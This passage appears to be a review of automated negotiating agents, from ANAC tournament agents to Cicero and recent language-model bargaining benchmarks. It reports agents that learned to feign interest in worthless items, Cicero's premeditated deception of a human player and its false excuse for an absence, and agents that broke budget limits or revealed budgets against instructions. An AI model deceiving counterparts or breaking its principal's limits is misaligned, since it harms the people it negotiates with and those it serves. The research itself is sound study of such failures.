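A tournament score shows that an agent did well without showing why. An agent might predict its opponent's wishes accurately and still lose because it concedes too fast. Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues, in *Decoupling Negotiating Agents to Explore the Space of Negotiation Strategies*, therefore split the agent's strategy into a bidding strategy, an opponent model and an acceptance condition. They call this the BOA architecture. Suppose the seller's agent has this design and the factory has just offered $1,000 for one-week delivery:

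1. The agent records the offer and updates its opponent model.
2. The bidding strategy sets a target, say a gain of $200, and lists the offers that meet it: $1,000 with four-week delivery or $1,100 with one-week delivery.
3. The opponent model estimates which of these the factory would like better, and the agent picks that one.
4. The acceptance condition compares the factory's offer, which would gain the seller $100, with the $200 offer it has ready. It rejects the first and sends the second.

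The acceptance decision comes last because many agents, like those with the concession curves of the 1990s, accept an offer only if it beats the one they are about to make.

### Inferring preferences from offers

In step 3, the factory would gain nothing from the four-week offer and $100 from the one-week offer. The seller's agent can't see those figures, but it can look at what the factory has asked for so far. Opponent models commonly assume that a negotiator concedes first on what it cares about least. If the factory has raised its price in every round while always asking for one-week delivery, then delivery probably matters to it. Many ANAC agents simply counted how often values appeared and changed in the rival's offers. A value that keeps appearing is probably one the rival likes, and an issue whose value keeps changing is probably unimportant to it.

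In one method from the survey, by Christoph Niemann and Florian Lang, the agent calculates a weight for each issue by dividing the rival's latest concession by the range of possible values and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose the factory raises its offer from $900 to $1,000 and keeps asking for delivery in one week. It has conceded a quarter of the $400 price range and none of the delivery range, so the raw weights are 0.75 for price and 1 for delivery. Scaled to add up to 1, they are 0.43 and 0.57.

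The factory's true weights are 0.67 and 0.33, so this first estimate ranks the two issues in the wrong order. It implies that the factory would pay about $530 extra for fast delivery, when the real figure is $200. The seller's agent still makes the right choice in step 3, because that choice depends only on whether fast delivery is worth more to the factory than the $100 it costs the seller. The error would matter if the agent used the estimate to decide how much to charge. Niemann and Lang treat such figures as evidence for updating a set of hypotheses.

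That updating follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the seller's agent thinks the factory is equally likely to be in a hurry or indifferent to the date. A factory in a hurry would ask for one week in 90 per cent of its offers, and an indifferent one in 50 per cent. After three offers that all ask for one week, the probability that the factory is in a hurry is

0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 = 0.85.

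The result depends on the 90 and 50 per cent figures, which the designer has to guess or take from past negotiations. The number of hypotheses also grows very quickly with the number of issues. Eight issues can be ranked by importance in 40,320 ways, and the agent also has to consider which values the rival prefers on each.

An agent that uses counting or Bayesian updating can mistake its opponent's habit for a preference. If nobody told the factory's agent that delivery was negotiable, it might copy "four weeks" from the order form into every offer. The seller's agent would conclude that the factory insists on four weeks and would never suggest the faster date.

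Other models estimate a rival's limit, deadline or next offer. At the time of the survey, those for limits and deadlines worked only in negotiations over a single quantity, such as price, and most assumed that the rival followed a known type of concession curve.

Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues rebuilt 21 ANAC agents in the BOA design and tried new combinations of modules to find out which ones mattered. They could test more than fifty acceptance conditions in a single negotiation, because agents that differ only in when they accept behave identically until one accepts. Of the 19 agents they tried to improve, 16 did better with a different acceptance condition, usually along with a different opponent model. Changing the acceptance condition often helped more than changing the opponent model. Under the most useful condition, an agent forecast its rival's future offers and accepted when waiting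 no longer looked worthwhile.

Opponent models may have mattered so little because the agents could exchange tens of thousands of offers in three minutes. Several finalists simply proposed random deals above their target until the rival accepted one. Two people might exchange only ten offers, and with so few, random search is unlikely to work and a good guess about the delivery date helps much more. This result is therefore a poor guide to slower negotiations.

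### Why the 2011 winner won

HardHeaded, from Delft University of Technology, won the 2011 final. It conceded on a fixed schedule and, when several offers were of similar value to itself, used a frequency count to choose the one its rival would prefer. Gahboninho, from Bar-Ilan University, came second. It used its first few offers to test whether the rival would adapt to it. If the rival did, Gahboninho conceded almost nothing, and if the rival did not, it conceded more. Gahboninho had won the qualifying round, scoring 0.756 to HardHeaded's 0.708.

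The organisers later repeated the final thirty times and published the average score of each agent against each of the others. Their table shows where HardHeaded's lead came from:

| Average utility | HardHeaded | Gahboninho |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 0.706 | 0.574 |
| Against the other six finalists | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Overall | 0.749 | 0.740 |

Gahboninho did better than HardHeaded against the other agents, but lost the title in the negotiations between the two, where it gave way. Those negotiations made up a seventh of its score in the final but only a seventeenth in the qualifying round, which also included weaker agents that it could exploit. The reversal between rounds may partly have other causes, since the final used fewer scenarios and the teams had two weeks to revise their agents.

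The scores in the same table imply that if a second copy of TheNegotiator, which finished fifth, had replaced Nice Tit-for-Tat, which finished seventh, Gahboninho would have scored 0.753 and HardHeaded 0.751. That difference is too small to determine a winner, so HardHeaded's clear win depended on the presence of an agent that finished near the bottom.

HardHeaded also depended on its rivals conceding. In a scenario about electricity use, where the two sides' interests conflicted strongly, two copies of HardHeaded never reached a deal and both scored zero. ANAC excluded matches between copies of the same agent from its ranking, but they would be common if a company sold one agent to both buyers and sellers.

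Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues then asked what would happen if entrants could switch to any finalist's strategy. They started from each of the 6,435 possible fields of eight entrants and let one entrant at a time make the most profitable switch. From 37 per cent of the starting fields, the process settled at seven copies of Gahboninho and one of Nice Tit-for-Tat. From the rest, it kept cycling through a set of fields in which HardHeaded always scored highest.

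The researchers also tested the finalists against two very simple opponents. One conceded steadily, and the agents that conceded least to it scored highest. The amount they conceded accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in their scores. The other opponent never conceded, and agents that conceded more to it tended to do better, but the amount they conceded accounted for only 20 per cent of the variation. A principal who expects to meet stubborn sellers would therefore learn little from an agent's results against ones that concede steadily.

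HardHeaded lost its advantage and ranked ninth among the agents tested when Baarslag, Hindriks and colleagues ran it against the eight finalists of 2012. These trials had no discounting and a deadline of 3,000 rounds instead of three minutes, so the new rivals may not be the only reason for its lower rank. HardHeaded's bidding strategy rose to third when combined with another agent's opponent model and the forecasting acceptance condition.

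### Agents facing people

The organisers later added a league in which agents negotiated with humans, and Mell, Gratch and colleagues report its first year in *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition*. Lin and Kraus had argued in their 2010 review, *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?*, that an agent meant to negotiate with people should not be tested only against other programs. People dislike unequal outcomes and return favours and slights, so they don't follow equilibrium strategies. A human buyer who suspects that the seller would make $280 might refuse to pay $1,180 for fast delivery, even though the buyer would gain $20 from the deal.

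In some experiments, agents that played their equilibrium strategy kept repeating the same offer. People became frustrated, and the talks often ended without a deal, even when everyone had full information. None of the agents in the review used an equilibrium strategy.

One of the oldest negotiating agents, Diplomat, played the board game Diplomacy, in which players make agreements that nobody can enforce. It estimated whether each rival would keep its promises, and decided partly at random whether to keep its own. It played well, and most of the human players could not tell which player was the program. But games took so long that its designers could not run enough for a statistically reliable result.

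AutONA bargained over price and quantity. At first it did worse than people, because it was not aggressive enough and many of its negotiations remained unfinished. After its designers adjusted its settings, it did about as well as people, but the designers expected to have to readjust them for each new environment.

The Cliff-Edge agent made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to each of a series of people. It offered the next person more after a rejection and less after an acceptance. It also learned from offers it had not made, by assuming, for example, that someone who accepted $40 would also have accepted $45. It earned more than the average human player. A later version kept separate records for men and women and earned more still, which shows that an agent that only maximises profit can end up treating people differently by sex.

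The best evidence that a general-purpose agent could negotiate as well as a person came from QOAgent, which negotiated with people over several issues. After each move, it used Bayes' rule to infer its counterpart's type from a fixed list. In several scenarios, it reached more agreements than people did and scored higher for its own side. The two sides' combined score was higher than when two people negotiated. However, its designers had to write the list of types in advance and had not shown that it could do equally well against other programs. It also slowed down when there were many possible offers.

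In one buying and selling experiment, human buyers did somewhat better against an automated seller than automated buyers had, apparently because they pushed the seller into larger concessions.

Nearly all of these agents exchanged structured offers or messages from a fixed set. The exception was a "virtual human" for training soldiers, which could hold a spoken conversation about moving a clinic out of a war zone but could not consider just any offer the trainee might make.

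## 2017 to 2024: agents that learned to bargain in ordinary language

Structured offers limit what the parties can discuss. If the order form for the machine has no field for delivery, neither agent can suggest a faster date. The buyer also can't ask why the price is so high. Free conversation removes these limits, but the parties may come away with different ideas of what they agreed to. A structured offer of $1,050 for one-week delivery avoids this because it contains the exact terms that the other side accepts.

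### Deal or No Deal

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook's AI laboratory trained the first agents that learned to read messages, make decisions and write replies, all from examples of human bargaining. Two players had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, adding up to 10 for the whole collection, and the two could not both get 10. They chatted, then separately entered the division they thought they had agreed. Both scored zero if their entries differed or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

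The researchers collected 5,808 conversations between paid online workers and trained a neural network on them to predict the next word. It wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly, averaging 4.7 points against people who averaged 5.8. One problem is that there are few ways to write "ok, deal" and many ways to phrase a counteroffer. Any particular acceptance therefore tends to be more probable than any particular counteroffer, so a model that writes what is probable gives in too easily.

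They tried two improvements. In self-play, the agent bargained with a frozen copy of the imitation model, and training made it more likely to repeat the wording of conversations that had scored well. The other was to plan before each message. The agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five complete continuations of each by writing both sides' lines, and sent the one with the best average result. Against people, the agents scored as follows:

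| Agent | Agent's average | Person's average | Negotiations ending in a deal | Agent's average when there was a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| With self-play | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

Only the agent with both improvements outscored the people it met. But it scored slightly fewer points for its principal than the agent that gave in too easily, because many of its negotiations failed. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, and people often preferred zero points to giving in. Against the imitation model it had practised on, which conceded much more readily, the same agent reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time and won by 8.3 points to 4.2.

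Lewis and colleagues kept the practice partner frozen because, when both agents kept learning, their language drifted away from human English. Two programs that train together can score well using language that only they understand. The researchers also added a round of imitation training after every four rounds of self-play to keep the language close to human English. Without such measures, an agent could bargain profitably for its principal but leave a transcript that nobody can read.

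The agents also learned to feign interest in items that were worthless to them. In one conversation, the agent valued only the two hats, at 5 points each, but first asked for everything except the ball, including four books. When the person refused, it conceded the books, kept both hats and scored 10 out of 10, while the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest. The agent was choosing messages that led to high scores. Lewis and colleagues found numerous such cases but did not say how often they occurred. The tactic would also fool the opponent models of the tournament era, since a model that counts how often a demand appears would rate the books as important.

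### Choosing the move before the words

In these agents, one network chose both the bargaining move and the words, so training for better deals also changed the language. He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, split the work between three components:

1. A parser uses simple keyword rules to reduce each incoming message to a bargaining move. "How about 150?" becomes propose(price=150).
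2. A manager looks only at the sequence of moves so far and picks the next one, such as counter(price=245).
3. A generator finds a sentence that a person used in a similar situation, and fills in the new price.

A developer can change the strategy without changing the rest, as in the three-module design of the tournament agents. The team tested the idea on 6,682 human conversations about real Craigslist advertisements, in which each buyer had a private target of 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the listed price.

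When an agent that worked directly with words was trained further for profit, its language deteriorated, and three sentences made up 81.6 per cent of everything it wrote. When the goal was a fair price or a long conversation, three sentences made up all of it. Agents with the split design, which trained on moves instead, stayed coherent. People rated how reasonably human the profit-seeking agents' behaviour was on a five-point scale, giving them 2.8 with the split design and 1.7 without it.

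Even after the split, the profit-seeking agent was stubborn. It got its full target price when it reached a deal, but it did so only 22 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for pairs of people. It had practised against a partner that, like Facebook's, gave way after a few turns of insistence. A hybrid agent did better. It learned which kind of move to make, while a hand-written rule set each counteroffer halfway between the two sides' latest prices. It reached a deal 75 per cent of the time, usually on better terms than the midpoint between the listed price and the buyer's target, and people rated it 3.6. But a counterpart who knows the rule can easily exploit it. If the factory offers $900, a seller who asks for $1,500 will get a counteroffer of $1,200.

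Reducing messages to moves also discards information, which loses much of the advantage of free conversation. In a sample conversation from He and colleagues, the seller of a television offers to take $245 and deliver it free, but the parser records only counter(245). If the factory wrote "$1,050 if you can deliver in a week", the component that sets the seller's price would receive the $1,050 but not the delivery condition.

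### Cicero

In 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) used a richer kind of move. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that plays Diplomacy, the same board game as the much older Diplomat program. Seven players compete for territory. Each turn they chat privately in pairs, then all submit their moves at once.

Cicero first predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far. It chooses its own best move, then a move for the person it is writing to that would help Cicero and that the person might plausibly make. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters, further trained on messages from 40,408 human games, writes a message to fit this pair of moves, called an intent. Filters then reject bad drafts. Cicero recalculates its plan whenever it sends or receives a message.

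To train the language model, the team had to label past messages with intents. Players' actual moves were unreliable labels, because people lie or change their minds. The team therefore used a second model to estimate the moves each message implied, and trained that model only on turns where a lie detector classified the player as honest. Experts found 93 per cent of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83 per cent for a version given the board state but no intents.

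The prediction step deals with a problem that any negotiator faces, which is how far to believe what the other side writes. In simplified form, the probability that a player makes move a is proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here τ(a) is the probability that a human player would make that move after such a conversation, Q(a) is the player's expected gain from it, and λ sets how much weight to give human habit. Suppose the seller of the machine writes that it will refuse anything below $1,150, and the factory is considering a final offer of $1,000. Past conversations suggest a 90 per cent chance of refusal, but the factory's agent estimates that the seller would gain $100 by accepting and nothing by refusing. With λ at $50, the weights are 0.9 for refusal and 0.1 × e², or 0.74, for acceptance, so the chance of acceptance is 45 per cent. With λ at $25, it is 86 per cent. The seller's statement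 still affects the prediction, but it has less effect the more the seller would lose by refusing.

This works well in Diplomacy because every player can see the board and estimate what the others stand to gain. The factory's agent can't see the seller's costs, so its Q would be a guess.

One set of filters caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another caught 65 per cent of messages that contradicted the intent, while rejecting 24 per cent of all drafts. A filter that misses more than a third of contradictory messages is tolerable in a game but far too unreliable for contracts. A third filter rejected messages that would hurt Cicero's own position, such as one telling a neighbour about a coming attack. A similar filter for the factory could block "our production line is idle until this arrives".

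Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people who did not know it was a program. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game.

### The dispute over deception

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) disputed this, based on the game transcripts. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and told Germany that England was convinced and they could attack. In another case, it broke a non-aggression agreement with a human player. After a ten-minute technical failure, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.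 According to The Washington Times (2024), Meta replied that it had trained its models only to play Diplomacy, which doesn't settle whether the messages were true.

The two sides were partly using different standards. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it has intentions. Cicero's designers had trained it to write messages that matched its plan at the time. It could promise a player support, change its plan after hearing from someone else, and attack the first player without warning. The third filter also removed some messages that would have warned a victim.

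The North Sea case is harder to excuse because Cicero made its plan with Germany before its promise to England. Park and colleagues call this "premeditated deception", which may suggest more planning than the design allowed, since Cicero weighed its messages only by their effect on the current turn and had no model of building trust over time. But it still misled England, so the claim of honesty was too strong.

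*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Cicero broke its promises. The researchers ran 24 games in which two to four people, who knew a program was playing, faced copies of Cicero. Cicero won 20. The researchers used software to extract promised moves from the messages and compare them with the moves that followed. By this count, Cicero broke a promise in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, and people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to each other.

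That is weak evidence for Cicero's honesty. Only about half of the broken promises that the software flagged were real, and it could not detect broken alliances, one of the main complaints. The players' impressions are no better evidence. They marked 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of those from other people. But of the 162 human messages they marked, the senders had privately labelled only five as lies.

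People lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They labelled 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, about 5 per cent of the total, compared with 45 of their messages to other people, about 2 per cent. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that this was because players expected Cicero not to hold grudges. People may also be less honest with a company's negotiating agent than with its staff.

Cicero may not have won its games through conversation. When it suggested a move to a person, it changed their plan 10.9 per cent of the time, about half as often as people did with each other. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, the best form of messaging gained about 0.2 more territories than random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more territories. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, told USC Viterbi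 in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero's real strength was knowing which moves to make.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes Diplomacy agents that avoid the problem of broken promises by agreeing on joint moves through binding contracts. The contracts are written in a formal language, so the agents can discuss only what that language covers.

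### General models with no bargaining training

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and millions of messages from players of a single game, Diplomacy. By 2023, a developer could set up a negotiation by describing it to a general language model in a prompt. In *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well this worked. They gave two models a setting, such as a landlord and tenant discussing rent, and one or two issues to negotiate. Each model also had a private table of what each outcome was worth to it. The models had ten rounds, and before each message they wrote a private note of the terms they would accept.

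Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed the entry test, which required one deal in ten attempts against themselves. The researchers counted agreement in two ways for the others. The looser count required only that the two sides' private notes matched, and the stricter one also required both to write a set closing phrase. Three of the models did as follows against copies of themselves:

| Model | Notes matched | Notes matched and both closed |
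|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 61% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | 28% | 19% |

When two copies of Claude 2 had matching notes, at least one of them never wrote the closing phrase in more than half of cases. An "accept" button would have prevented much of this problem, so some of the failures come from using free conversation rather than from poor bargaining.

GPT-4 was generally the most capable of these models, but it rarely reached a deal. When it did reach one in games where both sides wanted the same thing, it got 99 per cent of the possible payoff. All the models struggled when the two sides gave different weights to two issues, as the factory and seller do with price and delivery. A side could get 0.50 by splitting each issue evenly, and more by conceding on the issue it cared less about in return for gains on the other, but no model's deals averaged more than 0.56. GPT-4 reached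 a deal in only 5 per cent of these games. Because of the cost, it played only about 15 games of each kind, so its exact figures are unreliable. GPT-3.5 did best overall against other models.

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) introduced a harder game with six parties and five issues. In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports zone and needs money from a ministry. An environmental group, a union, the neighbouring cities and a governor also have demands. Of 720 possible packages, 55 are good enough for at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto. The agents take 24 turns in all and see only the last six messages. The company's agent then proposes a final package.

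Six copies of GPT-4 found an acceptable package in 81 per cent of games, compared with 20 per cent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 proposed packages below its own minimum 19 per cent of the time and revealed secret scores in a quarter of its messages. But GPT-4's result depended heavily on the prompt. When prompted to score earlier proposals, infer the others' wishes, list three candidate packages, choose one and plan ahead, it succeeded in only 15 per cent of games. Removing the scoring and the list of candidates raised this to 81 per cent, partly because GPT-4 had tended to pick whichever candidate was best for itself. The 81 per cent is also the best result from six prompts, each tested in about twenty games, so it probably overstates GPT-4's ability.

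These games had cooperative agents. Abdelnabi and colleagues then told some of the GPT-4 agents to be greedy, or told one to sabotage the talks:

| Agents with different instructions | Games ending in an acceptable package |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Environmental group greedy | 57% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project greedy | 65% |
| Company greedy | 27% |
| Saboteur that chooses its own victim | 63% |
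| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

The difference between 81 and 63 per cent is only about four games and could be chance, but the drop to 27 per cent is too large for that. A greedy company did the most damage because it had a veto and wrote the final proposal.

Greedy agents sometimes got what they wanted. In one game, the other parties gave in to the environmental group, and the company's agent proposed a final package worth 49 points to itself, although its minimum was 55. It was aiming for a ten-point bonus for unanimous agreement, which would have raised its score to 59, and at one point in its private reasoning it misstated its minimum as 49. A simple check in code, comparing the package's 49 points with the minimum of 55, would have blocked the offer.

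The saboteur was told to isolate one party by pushing packages that the victim would oppose and others might support. The other agents often stayed with the majority, though some noted privately that the saboteur's proposals were unusual. The saboteur did better when it was assigned a victim, especially when it wanted the same things as the company and the ministry. It then formed a coalition with them, and the victim got less from the final package. Counting only completed deals would miss this harm, because the parties could still reach a deal at the victim's expense.

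These scores are a poor guide to current agents because developers have since replaced the models tested with much stronger ones. The LLaMA 2 models could not manage one simple deal in ten attempts, but *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) reports that even fairly small general models can now complete full games of Diplomacy, including the conversation, without special training. Larger models did better, though their advantage was smaller than on ordinary language tests. Finishing a game is easier than beating experienced people, as Cicero did, and the main opponents in these trials were two small language models.

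## 2024 to 2026: testing language-model agents against bargaining theory

By 2026, nearly all negotiations between language-model agents in simple tests ended in a deal, so counting deals revealed little about an agent. In the simulated supply-contract negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, pairs of agents running on the same model agreed in 98.9 per cent of 2,160 negotiations. But they took more than twice as many rounds as bargaining theory predicts, and some of the weaker models signed contracts that lost their principals money. To find such faults, testers have to score the deals, even though there is no single correct deal to compare them with.

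### Scoring a deal without an answer key

Testers solve this by inventing the principals. They assign each side private values, show each agent only its own, and record binding offers separately from the conversation. Because the testers know both sides' values, they can calculate what each side gained and compare the result with a benchmark from theory. In the machine sale, the buyer's agent would see only the factory's $1,000 and $1,200, and the seller's agent only the $800 and $900. Possible outcomes then score as follows:

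| Outcome | Factory's gain | Seller's gain | Joint gain, as share of $300 | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week, $1,050 | $150 | $150 | 100% | 1.00 |
| One week, $1,150 | $50 | $250 | 100% | 0.56 |
| One week, $1,220 | −$20 | $320 | 100% | 0 |
| Four weeks, $900 | $100 | $100 | 67% | 0.44 |
| No deal | $0 | $0 | 0% | 0 |

The Nash score is the product of the two gains divided by the largest possible product, 22,500. Here a deal that leaves either side worse off scores zero. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, use this score for bargaining over a single price. For a buyer's limit v, a seller's cost c and a price p, it is

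4 × (v − p) × (p − c) / (v − c)²

Each measure misses something. In a count of agreements, the first four outcomes are equally good. The joint gain is the maximum $300 even at a price of $1,220, where the factory loses $20. The Nash score is higher for the $1,150 deal than for the four-week deal, although the factory gains twice as much from the latter. A developer working for the factory therefore has to look at the factory's own gain and count broken limits separately.

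Erdogan and colleagues also score the best offer that either agent made, whether or not the other accepted it. If the factory's agent proposed one week at $1,050 and then settled for four weeks at $900, it found the good deal but failed to close it. An agent that never mentioned delivery failed to find the deal at all, which needs a different fix.

The scores also depend on an accurate record of what the agents agreed. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), agents bargained in free text, and another model, GPT-4o, extracted the latest price and decided whether the buyer had accepted. If GPT-4o misread a message, the error would look like a mistake by the buyer. Structured offers reduce this risk but can still contain errors. In four of the supply contracts, GPT-4o-mini entered the price per unit in the field for the total payment, and the researchers had to correct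 the figures.

### What delay costs

In the supply-contract experiments, a seller makes a product for 30 a unit and a buyer resells it for 60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, while the seller considers both equally likely. The researchers tested nine models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini; Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash; and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B.

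The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which extends Rubinstein's solution to bargaining with private information. Each side acts on its beliefs about the other and updates them consistently as offers arrive. In this equilibrium, a buyer who opens reveals its demand through the quantity it requests, and the seller accepts at once. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. Bargaining would therefore last 1.25 rounds on average, but the agents took an average of 2.98.

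The agents' contracts achieved 95.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint profit before any deduction for delay. Although the prompts specified how much value each side would lose with every round of delay, the agents kept only 66.2 per cent after that deduction, compared with 96.4 per cent in the equilibrium.

Suppose each round of delay in the machine sale destroys 10 per cent of the remaining gain. A one-week deal in the first round is worth $300 to the two sides together. The same deal in round three is worth $300 × 0.9 × 0.9 = $243, so they lose $57 without either side getting a better price. If three-quarters of deals closed in round one and the rest in round two, as in the equilibrium, the average joint gain would be $292.50.

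This loss is realistic only if rounds are slow, and two programs can exchange offers in seconds. The researchers describe the delay charge, a steep 10, 30 or 60 per cent a round, as a stress test. In the machine sale, waiting three more weeks costs the factory $200, or about $9.50 a day, so a 10 per cent loss would mean rounds about three days apart. That gap is plausible if a manager approves each offer, but not if the agents finish within a minute.

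Including delay charges in the score can reverse a ranking. Before these charges, Qwen3-Max achieved 98.7 per cent of the possible joint profit, close to the best result. But it took the most rounds, so its score fell to 50.8 per cent after the charges, the lowest of the nine models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and cheaper model, then came first with 79.3 per cent. A developer who relied on either ranking without working out the principal's own cost of waiting could choose the wrong model.

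### Deals that break the principal's limit

Zhu and colleagues tested whether agents stayed within a budget. They used 50 real products from electronics, vehicles and property, and paired nine models as buyers and sellers, with each model playing both roles. Each buyer's agent had one of five budgets, from 20 per cent above the list price to 20 per cent below the seller's cost. At the lowest budget no acceptable deal existed, so the agents should have walked away.

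| Model | Bought above budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |

No agent overspent when its budget was at or above the list price. The failures occurred when the agent had to refuse a deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

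An agent can also overpay while staying within its budget. When the budget was 20 per cent above the list price, some agents paid more than the list price. In the conversations the researchers read, this often happened after the seller asked for the budget early on. The agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller based its price on it. The average discount was also nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Some of that gap arises because an agent with a small budget can only close deals at low prices. Still, if a factory enters $1,200 as its budget, its agent may treat a price of $1,150 as a success.

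Some buyer agents kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its final price, until they hit the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most often, particularly when its budget was low.

GPT-4o-mini's low rate in the table is misleading, because the same model signed losing contracts in 33.9 per cent of negotiations as a buyer in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. An agent can stay within a budget by comparing two numbers, but a buyer judging a supply contract also has to estimate how many units it will sell. In 109 of the 138 losing contracts in those experiments, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. The three weakest models together signed losing contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the three strongest signed none against copies of themselves.

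Before the factory's agent commits to a deal, the check has to calculate what the whole deal is worth, because a $1,200 price cap alone would let the agent overpay for slow delivery.

The opponent also affects how often an agent breaks its limit. When no good deal was possible in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3 per cent of negotiations overall and 11.5 per cent of those against o3. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 1.9 and 9.5 per cent. Each model faced five opponents equally often, so all of these losses occurred against o3, and a developer who tested GPT-4.1 only against itself would have seen none.

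### Which agents win the larger share

In December 2026, Yale University publicised an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. The release didn't name the models or the winner, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), but the description matches the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues published in April. The tournament's models were at least a generation old by December.

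Every model bargained with every model, including itself, over the same 600 products. A worthwhile deal existed for 400 of them. The seller posted an opening price, and the agents had up to ten rounds. The table shows each model's average share of the surplus where a deal was possible, multiplied by how often it reached one:

| Model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
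| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

In both roles, o3 won the largest share of the surplus and had the highest deal rate, although a hard bargainer might be expected to lose more deals. As seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price quickly. Bergemann and colleagues compare this to price discrimination, in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay. Buyers that gave in early paid more. o3 kept 88.4 per cent of the surplus against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 67.7 per cent against a copy of itself.

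Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded fastest as a buyer. It got the smallest share and completed the fewest deals, at 86.4 per cent, so conceding faster did not lead to more agreements.

The tournament compared five models that differ in many ways. The researchers did not change one model's opening price while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same, so the results can't establish that high openings caused o3's success. The products also suited high openings. For second-hand goods, the seller's cost was 30 to 45 per cent of the advertised price, so three times cost was close to what a buyer would expect. In the machine sale, three times cost would be about $2,700, more than twice the factory's limit, and a human buyer might leave.

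Bergemann and colleagues also tried to train better bargainers from two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. They first trained the models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most cases, but it made the larger model too selective. When it was selling to GPT-4.1, its deal rate fell from 97.3 to 49.3 per cent. Even at its highest share in any price range, it would have captured only about a third of the available surplus overall, less than the 38 per cent it captured before training.

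Reinforcement learning brought the deal rate back to 99.0 per cent and the share of surplus back to about its original level. This happened because the part of the reward that measured profit was zero both for walking away and for accepting a losing deal, so the model had no reason to prefer walking away. When the smaller model was selling to o3-mini and no good deal existed, it accepted a loss in 4 per cent of cases before training, 0.25 per cent after imitation and 6.5 per cent after reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest an explicit penalty for losing deals. Without one, a developer who trains only on completed, profitable deals may produce an agent that can't refuse a losing deal.

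### Knowing what the other side wants

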